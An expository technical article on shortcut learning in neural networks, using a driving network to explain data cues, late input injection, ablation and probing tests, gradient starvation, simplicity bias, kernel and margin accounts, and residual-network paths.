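# Shortcut learning in neural networks: how training bypasses the intended computation path, and how the depth of input injection changes it

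## Shortcuts in the data and shortcuts through the network

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network scores well by using a rule that its designers did not intend and that fails when conditions change. An image classifier may label cows correctly when they stand on grass but fail on a cow at the beach, because it relied on the grass. The problem predates the name, and versions of it are known in other fields as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's posture.

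Researchers also use the word "shortcut" for a path through the network that reaches the output more easily than the deep main computation, such as a connection that skips most of the layers or an extra input that arrives near the end. The network's builders expect the main computation to produce the answer, but training can produce a network that relies almost entirely on the easier path. Shortcuts in the data and shortcuts through the network often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may not affect the other.

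### Layers, loss and a network that drives

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures the gap between the network's outputs and the correct answers as a single number, and gradient descent lowers that number in small steps. Each step calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One step is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on the training data have the same loss, even if their layers compute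 those outputs differently.

The running example is a driving network. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks in a simulator to copy an expert driver, a program with full access to the state of the simulated town. At each moment the network receives one camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left", and it outputs the controls. The loss is the difference between these controls and the expert's. Most of the computation is meant to happen in the backbone, the deep main part of the network. Here the backbone is a 34-layer image network, which has to pick out lanes, other cars and traffic lights.

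The speed reading is side information, an extra input beside the main one. A single image gives little indication of how fast the car is moving, and as Codevilla and colleagues point out, without the speed the network cannot learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. So engineers cannot simply remove the input to avoid trouble it might cause.

Engineers can choose the layer at which side information joins the network, called its injection depth. Early injection happens near the input and late injection near the output. In the design that Codevilla and colleagues built on, from *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), the image passes through eight convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filter at every position in the picture) and two fully connected ones, while the speed passes through a small module of its own. *Detrive* (2023), a later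 driving paper, explains that the network then joins the two results and another small module turns the combination into actions. The point where two separately processed inputs first combine is the fusion layer, which comes late in this design. Information about a red light passes through ten layers before reaching it, while the speed passes only through its small module. For early injection, an engineer could instead add the speed to the image as an extra channel, so that every layer of the backbone processed both.

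### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the usual definition of a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat any trained network as a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to answers, and sort these rules by the tests they pass. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Others also succeed on new examples from the same source, which researchers usually test by randomly splitting one dataset into a part for training and a part for testing. A shortcut generalises to these new examples but fails on data that differ in some systematic way, where the intended solution still succeeds.

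Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures that broke the link between position and shape, so it had been sorting by position. This positional rule is not especially simple, since the network has to combine row and column to apply it.

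At least three rules solve the original task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis, who retell the example in The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, stress that position and shape are equally valid solutions given the training pictures. People nevertheless pick shape without thinking. Separating the rules requires pictures on which they disagree. For instance, randomising the size of the objects breaks the pixel-counting rule.

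The definition depends on what humans intend, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that people may disagree about which solution is the intended one. It also depends on which changed conditions are tested. A shortcut that passes every available test will be mistaken for the intended solution until someone devises a test it fails.

The shortcuts a network can take depend on its architecture as well as its data. In a footnote to the stars and moons example, Geirhos and colleagues say that a convolutional network trained on the same pictures could not have taken this shortcut, because its design keeps it from tying a category to a location.

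### Cue and route

A shortcut cue is a feature of the data that predicts the training target but stops predicting it when conditions change. A shortcut route is a path through the network that reaches the output without passing through the computation the designer intended. Researchers can look for cues without examining the network's internals. Routes are part of the architecture, so they exist before the network receives any data.

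A misleading cue can affect the output through the intended path. If most of the braking in the driving data happened at dusk, an orange sky would predict braking. The sky is part of the camera image, so its colour can only affect the controls through the backbone, which has learned to use the wrong feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied such cues in four kinds of image classifier. In one experiment they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each photograph and made the digit match the photograph's category in nearly all the training images. They divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on clean images and others on the altered ones, to measure how much each block contributed to the later errors. No single block accounted for the errors, so there was no single connection to cut. Early blocks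 mostly added information about the misleading cue, and deep blocks mostly lost the features that would have worked on clean images.

A shortcut through the network can also cause trouble when the data contains no misleading cue. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) built a deliberately excessive 128-layer network for recognising handwritten digits and added a long connection from the input past the first half. With this connection the network trained and its loss fell, but the first 64 layers carried no useful signal. The connection carried ordinary digit images, so the data did not cause the problem.

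In the driving network, the speed input offers a shortcut both in the data and through the network. A car stopped at a red light, for example, nearly always stays stopped for the next moment, so in recorded driving low speed predicts no acceleration. Codevilla and colleagues call the result the inertia problem, in which the trained car stops too much and has difficulty starting again. The correlation alone could lead the network to rely on speed, but late injection also gives speed a short path to the controls. How much each contributes to the problem is a question about injection depth that driving results alone do not settle.

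*PerturBot* (2026), a paper on robot arms, gives an exact definition of a shortcut in the data. Let $d$ be the decision, $s$ the shortcut cue and $e$ the evidence that ought to matter. The conditional mutual information $I(d; e \mid s)$ measures how much the evidence adds to a prediction of the decision once the cue is known. A shortcut exists when this quantity vanishes on the successful demonstrations used for training. For the car, $d$ is the pedal, $s$ the speed and $e$ the traffic light. At most moments the light adds next to nothing to the prediction, and nearly all of what it does add comes from the few frames in which it turns green while the car is standing still. More hours of the same driving do not change the proportion of such frames, which is why *PerturBot* warns that scale alone does not necessarily remove a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues had made much the same point about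 large image collections.

A cue can change which input the output depends on. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports an experiment on a classifier that takes medical images and text. By the paper's own attribution measure, the text normally accounted for 71.7% of the decision. When the experimenters planted a hospital marker in the images, the image accounted for 77.7%. The marker imitates a real case described by Geirhos and colleagues, in which a pneumonia detector had learned to recognise the hospital that took the X-ray and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

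A good training score does not show that a network performed the intended computation, so finding out what it computes requires other tests. This is a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), models that had a caption available beside each image during training later averaged about 55% on a visual test with the image alone, while their counterparts trained without captions averaged about 75%.

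### Three tests for a bypass

A network bypasses its backbone when its output depends on the shortcut route and hardly on the backbone. Researchers check for this mainly by ablation and by examining the backbone's features directly. In ablation, they remove or blank an input or part of the network and measure how much the output changes.

**Blanking the main input** tests whether the output depends on it. For the car, a tester replaces every camera frame with a grey rectangle, leaves the speed reading alone, and compares the controls. If they stay the same, the output does not depend on the camera. The test can also provide evidence against a shortcut. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, gave GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model it tested, its 522 tasks with the images and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 on all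 three, about what guessing at two-way questions would produce. By contrast, *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) gave 14 models multiple-choice questions without the sound and video they referred to, and the models averaged about 41%, where chance was 25%, so some of their ordinary score is available from the wording alone.

A change in the output after blanking is harder to interpret, because a blank is an unusual input. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out parts of an image pushes predictions towards unrelated categories. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example in which a standard image network classified a partly masked photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, apparently because the mask looked like one. A driving network that brakes at a grey rectangle may likewise be reacting to the grey itself. Conversely, most driving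 is routine, so the mean error may hardly change under blanking even if the camera matters a great deal at the occasional junction.

A variant of the test trains a second network that never receives the main input. A strong score from this network shows that the task can be done without that input, but not that the original network ignores it. In natural language inference, for example, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained a model on the hypotheses alone, and it got 70% right, against 91% for a model with both sentences. To test whether the full model was ignoring the premise, they took examples that a simple or partial model had got right and rewrote the premise so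 that the correct answer changed. The full model followed the edit 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% of the time when the answer changed from "open" to "implied", a result their summary doesn't mention. On the whole, the full model did use the premise. The same kind of test for the car would change the light in the picture from red to green and check whether the network's use of the pedals changes.

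A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a model scores poorly without the main input. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed datasets with trivial patterns that appear only when both parts of the input are present, so a model given only one part cannot find them.

To cut the route through the speed module, the experimenter replaces the module's output with zeros and leaves the camera input unchanged. If driving collapses, the network's output depended on that route. This alone doesn't show a bypass, since there are legitimate reasons to use speed when driving. It suggests one if removing the image also hardly changes the network's output.

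Cutting a single input can understate how much it contributes. *Malformer* (2026) describes a malware detector with four inputs, which represent each program as text, as a graph, as an image and as sound. Zeroing the image module lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and removing the graph alone lowered it by 3.3. Removing both lowered it by 19.4 points, far more than the 3.7 points of the separate losses combined, so the network had been using each input to make up for the loss of the other. The paper cautions that its training procedure had already switched inputs off at random, so the network had practice working without them. A network without such practice might do badly after a cut merely because it had never encountered zeroed inputs.

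Researchers can also keep one pathway and remove the rest. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) scores each input's pathway by itself. In one conventionally fused network, the text pathway reached 55.3%, with a wide margin of error, on a benchmark where text alone is enough to reach 74.9%. Joint training had left the pathway intact but weak, which cutting it would not have revealed.

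**Probing the backbone.** A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's frozen features to test what information they hold. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the term, compare probes to thermometers because they take a reading at each layer without changing the network. In the car, a probe might try to tell red lights from green using the backbone's last layer. If it fails, the features may lack information about the light, or they may hold it in a form that no linear classifier can extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) illustrates the second possibility with a non-linear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear ones.

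A probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline, because high accuracy need not reflect anything the network has learned. Alain and Bengio found that random, untrained layers cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) recommends comparing it with accuracy on such random features, or on a control task in which the labels are shuffled and the probe can only succeed by memorising.

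Even when a well-controlled probe finds information in a network's features, the network may not use it, because the probe and the network's own output layers are trained separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that features can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Testing whether the network uses the information requires changing the features. Belinkov describes experiments in which Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical properties from a language model's features and found that the model did not always depend on properties a probe could read easily. Giulianelli and colleagues, by contrast, nudged a model's features in the direction a probe indicated and improved its handling of subject-verb agreement. The equivalent test for the driving network is to erase the colour of the light from the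 backbone's features and see whether the car still stops.

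## Why gradient descent learns the easy route first

When two rules fit the training data equally well, gradient descent still tends to learn the easier one first. The loss is then so low that little gradient remains to drive learning of the harder one. Researchers broadly agree on this, but they disagree about what makes a rule easy and how much of the problem comes from the data or from the way networks train.

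### How one feature starves another

Suppose the driving network only has to decide whether the car should move off ($y=+1$) or stay put ($y=-1$). Logistic regression, about the simplest model that can make such a decision, adds up its weighted inputs to get a score $u = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The probability it gives to the correct answer is $p = 1/(1+e^{-yu})$. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is $-\log p$, and its gradient is

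$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = -(1-p)\,y\,x_j .$$

The factor $1-p$ is the error, the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong answer. Each weight changes in proportion to the error times its own feature. All the weights share this error, so anything that reduces it slows learning for every weight.

Let $x_1$ be the car's speed and $x_2$ the traffic light, and suppose both predict the answer perfectly. The light fills only a few pixels, so we make its input a fifth as large: $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = 0.2y$. Both weights start at zero and the step size is 0.1. At the first step the error is 0.5, which gives a signal of 0.5 for the speed's weight and 0.1 for the light's. The speed's weight therefore grows five times as fast. Its input is also five times as large, so the speed contributes 25 times as much to the score as the light does.

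| Steps | Error | Signal for the light's weight | Confidence from the light alone | Same, if trained without the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.020 | 52% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.0020 | 54% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 59% | 99.7% |

After 1,000 steps the model is 99% confident on its training data, but when the speed is set to zero, its confidence drops to 54%, only slightly better than chance. The small size of the light is only part of the reason, because a model trained on the light alone reaches 79% in the same number of steps (last column). Training the model that has both inputs a hundred times longer barely helps. If the speed pointed the wrong way, the model after 1,000 steps would give the wrong answer with nearly 99% confidence.

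This is gradient starvation, in which one feature loses its training signal because another has already reduced the error. The same applies to routes through a network. The gradient for a weight deep in the backbone is also the error multiplied by how strongly the output responds to that weight, so when a speed module reduces the error, it weakens the backbone's training signal.

Other losses have a similar effect. With squared error, the gap between target and output replaces $1-p$. With the hinge loss, the signal stays at full strength until the score passes a threshold, then drops to zero.

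### Rare features and weak features

The name comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a network with one hidden layer under strong assumptions, including that a straight boundary can separate the classes. In their example, every member of a class contains one feature and only a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contains a second. Neither feature ever occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Training stops when the network reaches confidence $1-\delta$ on all the members. They proved that its confidence on an example containing only the rarer feature is then at most

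$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}.$$

If training continues to 99.99% confidence, the limit is 72% when a tenth of the class has the rarer feature and 52% when only a hundredth has it.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs by brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. A standard deep network scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones. The researchers attributed this to frequency, since brightness was present in every picture and details such as whiskers were not. But brightness is also very easy to detect, so the result could come from how common the feature is or how easy it is. The low score shows that the network did not classify by whiskers, but it may still have learned about them.

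A more general definition appeared two years later, when Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, split what a very wide network can learn from its data into separate features, each with a strength $s$. Let $z_j^*$ be the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

so that making feature $i$ stronger leaves the trained network responding less to feature $j$. They proved that this happens with cross-entropy when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the same examples. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights, and the features are mathematical directions that need not match anything a person would name, such as colour or shape.

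A very small change in the data can trigger this effect. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift opened a straight gap of 0.1 between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, nor did a different optimiser or standard methods against overfitting.

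Their best-known test is weaker evidence than it looks. The network had to tell digits below five from the rest, and a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of one part of the training data and 90% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. Accuracy fell from 91.1% in training to 23.7% in the test. But colour was the better predictor in training, so any method that predicted those labels well would have used it.

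Their experiment with celebrity photographs avoids this problem because the network had to recognise hair colour, which is visible in the picture. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. The network scored 94.6% overall but 40.4% on blond men, its worst group. It had apparently relied on features that go with gender, although it could have done better by using hair colour itself.

Pezeshki and colleagues add that gradient starvation can help when the strong feature still works on new data, because ignoring the weak features protects the network from overfitting.

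### What makes a feature easy

The easy feature was larger in the worked example and more common in the 2018 theorem. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) instead measures ease by the shape of the boundary a feature requires, counting the straight pieces needed to separate the classes as well as possible using that feature alone. A feature that is negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, it needs four. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find the rule with the simplest boundary.

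The artificial datasets contained one simple feature and many banded ones. Each feature predicted the label perfectly on its own. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled the values of some features across examples, which breaks their link with the label. When they shuffled the simple feature, the network ranked the classes no better than chance. Shuffling all the banded features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the simple feature used the banded ones and scored 100%, which shows that the banded features could be learned.

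Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, pairing every zero with a car and every one with a truck. Four standard image networks scored 100% using only the digit, even though one of those architectures could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

They also proved a version of the result for a one-hidden-layer network trained with the hinge loss. The weights on the simple feature grew, while the weights on a banded feature hardly moved from their random starting values. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier evidence came from partly artificial datasets, where features are relatively easy to define. They gave a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer and showed that the bias occurs in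 them.

A network can often use a simple cue without any hidden layers. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) compared a 56-layer network with a classifier that had no hidden layers, on digits whose colours revealed the answer. The deep network scored 99.9%, and the classifier scored 2.9 percentage points lower. On ordinary digits, the deep network's accuracy fell to 38.4%. Although it had enough layers to learn shapes, it had learned little that a single layer could not.

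A feature's size also affects whether a network prefers it, so counting boundary pieces does not explain every preference. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore separated two properties that earlier work had often mixed: predictivity, which is how often a feature gives the right label by itself, and availability, which is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input. They object that the "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation combines the two.

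To vary a feature's predictive value and availability independently, researchers generated examples from two hidden numbers, an intended feature that was right 90% of the time and a cue that was right less often. They controlled availability by multiplying a feature by a constant before mixing it into a 100-dimensional input, or by passing it through extra random layers that the network would have to undo. After training, they presented 900 combinations of the two numbers and measured how closely the network's decisions followed each one. They then subtracted the reliance on the cue that a statistically optimal classifier would show. The cue's predictive value cannot explain the remainder, which they call shortcut bias.

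Fully connected networks relied too much on a cue that was right 85% of the time but 64 times as large as the intended feature, and adding layers made this bias worse. The experiment varied the depth of the whole network, not the injection depth, but it suggests that a deeper backbone may not prefer the intended feature. In an image version, an 18-layer network had to use the colours of a circle and a square, and it favoured the larger shape even when that shape's colour was less predictive.

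Linear models showed little such bias, although the linear model in the worked example relied mostly on the larger feature. The results differ because speed and light both predicted perfectly in that example. Larger weights then always lower the loss a little more, so no finite weights are best, and the size of each feature affects the direction in which the weights grow. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, neither feature predicts perfectly, so a linear model has one best balance between them. If a feature doubles in size, training can halve its weight and give the same predictions.

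### The kernel account

The neural tangent kernel gives a way to calculate which features a network will learn fastest. For two examples $x$ and $x'$, it is

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $\theta$ its weights. The number measures how much a small training step on $x'$ also changes the output on $x$. Two photographs with the same background, for instance, may have a high value, because learning from one shifts the answer on the other. In a real network the kernel changes as the weights change. In an infinitely wide network it stays constant, so its value at the start determines the whole course of training.

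The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the data that the kernel rescales without changing their shape. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the factor by which it rescales eigenfunction $i$. With squared error, the error along eigenfunction $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $t$ is the training time. The network therefore learns the patterns with large eigenvalues, called the leading eigenfunctions, first.

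*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) used this to explain shortcuts that arise because most of the training data share a cue. The paper assumed a linear network, one without non-linear functions between its layers, for which the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. It also assumed that the data form a Gaussian mixture, a set of round clusters. The cue agrees with the label in the large clusters but not in the small ones. For example, if most cats in the data are dark and most dogs are light, the few light cats and dark dogs form the small clusters.

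Under these assumptions, the eigenvalue of a direction is the average spread within the clusters plus a term that grows with the share of the data lying along that direction. This is because examples in the same cluster resemble each other, so a training step on one also helps with all the others. A direction that serves a large cluster gets many more of these steps than one that serves a small cluster.

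Suppose the data form four clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions from the origin, each at distance 1, and each cluster has a variance of 0.1. The cue agrees with the label in 95% of the data, so the two large clusters hold 47.5% each and the two small ones 2.5% each. The eigenvalues are 0.575 for the directions of the large clusters and 0.125 for those of the small clusters. When the error along the large-cluster directions has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error along the small-cluster directions is still at 37%.

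A difference in speed would matter less if the slower features eventually caught up. Lim and colleagues show that they need not. For centres at right angles, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\bar{\sigma}^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\bar{\sigma}^2$ the average variance. In the example, the large clusters end with a weight of 0.83 and the small ones with 0.20. If the variance were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the weights would be nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.96. When clusters are spread out, putting weight on any direction adds noise to the output for every example, and that is worth accepting only for a direction that serves many of them.

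These final weights minimize squared error among linear functions, so any method that found the optimum would reach them. The kernel explains why gradient descent learns the cue first, but the cue keeps its influence because of the make-up of the data and the restriction to linear functions.

Hermann and colleagues used the same kind of kernel for a different purpose. They compared two-layer networks with and without a non-linear function (the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) and proved that rescaling a feature biases the ReLU network but not the linear one. Their proof assumes that the clusters have very little spread and approximates the ReLU kernel with a simpler formula. Lim and colleagues consider the assumption about spread risky, because when clusters are tight, the share of data in each one stops affecting the final weights. The two papers' results on linear networks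 are compatible, because Hermann and colleagues vary the size of a feature, while Lim and colleagues vary how many examples contain it.

Experiments on real networks offer some support for the kernel account. In small convolutional networks, Lim and colleagues found that the leading features concentrated on the background in bird photographs and on the edges of faces in a hair-colour task. In a pretrained 18-layer network, the labels implied by the shortcut matched the leading eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. However, Lim and colleagues had chosen those shortcut labels by hand after looking at the network's predictions, which partly guaranteed that the labels would closely match the predictions. They also note that a cluster's distance from the origin can affect learning speed and final weight in opposite ways, which limits what we can infer about a trained network from the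 kernel.

### Are the data alone to blame?

A common explanation of shortcut learning, which doesn't depend on this theory, is that a good learner uses the cue because it improves predictions on the training data, and the problem appears only when the data change. This explains the result with coloured digits, where colour predicted better than shape, but not the result with banded features, where the network ignored perfect predictors.

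Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, tested the explanation on very simple data. Each example had 300 numbers. The first equalled the label exactly, the second was a cue that matched the label 90% of the time, multiplied by 10, and the other 298 were random noise. The first number alone determines the label, so the best predictor ignores the cue. The researchers trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the cue was wrong 90% of the time.

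The model scored 100% in training but under 40% in the test, even after 50,000 passes through the data. Its training loss was around one billionth, so training had not stalled. By the definition in *PerturBot*, the data did not contain a shortcut, because the exact feature still adds about 0.47 bits of information once the cue is known.

Puli and colleagues trace the result to margins. The margin of an example is its label times the model's score, so a large positive margin means a confident correct answer. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the max-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The exact feature needs a weight of 1 to give an example a margin of 1, but the enlarged cue needs a weight of only 0.1, which is a hundred times smaller when squared.

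Using the cue alone, the model would get about 100 of the 1,000 training examples wrong. It can correct one of these by adding weights that match that example's noise. With 298 noise inputs, this raises the example's margin by about 298 units but typically changes any other example's margin by only about 17, the square root of 298. The model can therefore memorise the exceptions with little effect on the others. The results are consistent with this explanation: on new data, the model got about 90% right where the cue held and about 30% where it failed.

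The theorem shows that the max-margin solution relies more on the cue than on the exact feature if the cue fails on less than a tenth of the training examples, there are enough noise inputs, and the cue is large enough. It does not specify the constants that determine what counts as "enough", and a 90% cue is at the boundary of the first condition. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so an excess of weights does not explain the result.

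Puli and colleagues also proved that, in this setting, a model with the same margin on every example must use only the exact feature, and they based loss functions on this result. Lim and colleagues respond that margins cannot fully explain shortcut learning. In their analysis, a very strong penalty on the size of the outputs, which stops margins from growing, leads to the same decision boundary as squared error. In their clustered data, that boundary still favours the cue.

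Both results can be true because the data differ. In the data of Puli and colleagues, one input equals the label exactly, so squared error can reach zero. When there are more examples than weights, it reaches zero only if the model uses that input alone, so controlling margins removes the shortcut. In the Gaussian mixture, spread within the clusters prevents any linear function from fitting the labels exactly, so the shortcut remains even when margins are controlled.

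The data matter, since both arguments depend on how many examples the cue fits, but the information in the data does not alone determine which features a network uses. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a preference for simple rules can also lead to unfair results, even when the groups in the data are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut, because one group may be harder for a model to learn than another.

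### When the cue is slightly less predictive

Cues in real data usually fail now and then, and these accounts differ about what should happen when they do.

If the data alone determined what a network learns, its use of the cue would depend on whether the intended feature ever fails. The network should ignore the cue if the intended feature is always right, but give it some weight if both features make mistakes. In the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, where the intended feature is right 90% of the time and the cue 85%, the optimal classifier gives the cue about four-tenths of the weight it gives the intended feature. Shortcut bias is any reliance on the cue beyond the optimal amount.

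Gradient starvation by itself should only delay learning about the light. Suppose that in the worked example the speed gives the right answer 90% of the time and the light always does. Once the model has fitted the speed as well as it can, the exceptions still produce large errors, which leave the training signal for the light at 36% of its original strength. If the speed is right 99% of the time, 4% remains. Because the speed can never fit the exceptions, this remaining signal eventually leads the model to rely on the light. The shortcut can last only if the network has some other way to fit the exceptions.

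Memorisation would explain a result from Shah and colleagues, who trained networks on data with a simple feature that was 95% predictive and banded features that were 100% predictive. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, so the networks had relied on it entirely. Most of them scored above 99% in training but only about 95% on new data. They had fitted nearly all the training examples that the simple feature got wrong, without learning the rule that would have covered new ones. Simplicity bias correctly predicts that the networks would use the simple feature, but not how much less predictive it would have to be before they stopped relying on it.

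The availability theory gives a threshold, at least for the simplified ReLU network. The bias favours the feature with the larger product of size and class separation, where separation is the distance of a class's average from zero, in standard deviations. Separation is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The bias therefore favours an 85% cue over a 90% intended feature if the cue is more than about 1.24 times as large. This threshold is low, but the theorem gives only the direction of the bias, which could be tiny. Hermann and colleagues made the cue 64 times as large as the intended feature in their experiments on depth.

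On the kernel account, the outcome changes gradually as the cue becomes less reliable. In the four-cluster example, the large clusters end with about 4.1 times the weight of the small ones when the cue is right 95% of the time, and 2.5 times when it is right 90% of the time.

The margin account gives the most specific predictions. If the intended feature is perfect and the cue rarely fails, the model should still rely mostly on the cue, as long as the cue is large and the model has enough noise inputs to memorise the exceptions. Without the noise inputs, this preference should disappear. The theorem does not apply if the intended feature is also imperfect.

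For the driving network, the exceptions are the few frames in which the light turns green for a standing car. These should train the backbone to use the light, but a 34-layer image network could reach an equally low training loss on them by memorizing a particular shopfront or parked van.

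## Skip connections that let a network avoid its deeper layers

In the examples so far, a route was easy because some feature needed little computation. A network's wiring can also provide an easy route, whatever the feature. A skip connection carries the input of a layer, or of a short block of layers, around the block and adds it to the block's output. If $y_{i-1}$ enters block $i$ and $f_i$ is the computation inside it, the output is

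$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1}).$$

A network built from such blocks is called a residual network, and the driving network's 34-layer backbone is one. Each block only has to compute a correction to its input. If no correction helps, the block can set the correction to zero and pass its input on unchanged.

According to *On residual network depth* (2025), designers introduced skips to solve the degradation problem, in which very deep networks without skips trained badly. Part of the difficulty is that the gradient, the error signal that training sends backwards, can shrink because every layer multiplies it by some factor. If that factor is 0.25, only about a millionth of the signal remains after ten layers. A skip changes a block's factor from $a_i$ to $1 + a_i$, where $a_i$ measures how strongly the block's correction responds to its input, so the signal survives even when $a_i$ is close to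 zero.

### Eight paths through three blocks

Applying the formula three times gives

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big).$$

At each block the signal can go through the computation or around it, so there are $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ paths from input to output. They are easiest to see in the gradient. If each factor is a single number, the gradient is

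$$(1+a_1)(1+a_2)(1+a_3) = 1 + a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_1a_2 + a_1a_3 + a_2a_3 + a_1a_2a_3,$$

with one term for each path. Suppose every $a_i$ is 0.25:

| Blocks on the path | Number of paths | Gradient along each | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 51.2% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 38.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.063 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.8% |

The path through all three blocks, which is the only path in a network without skips, supplies less than a hundredth of the gradient.

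Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) introduced this view of the network in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They studied an image classifier with 54 blocks of two layers each, which has $2^{54}$ paths. More than 95% of these pass through 19 to 35 blocks. To measure the gradient along paths of a given length, they chose that many blocks at random, sent the error signal back through those and around all the others, and recorded how much of it reached the input. This amount fell roughly exponentially with path length. Multiplying it by the number of paths of each length showed that nearly all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. The table's factor of 0.25 per block would produce about the same range.

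The multiplication assumes that the contributions of different paths add up and never cancel, and the measurement used a network that had already finished training. Veit and colleagues avoided both problems in a second experiment, where they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so training never used the long paths. The network's error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for ordinary training, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the final network still used all 54 blocks, so the result doesn't show that 23 would have been enough.

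*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested a design with fewer layers that puts several computations side by side in each block. With the same number of weights, a 14-layer version had an error of 6.42%, while two 110-layer residual networks had 6.61% and 6.37%. An 8-layer version did worse, at 7.37%.

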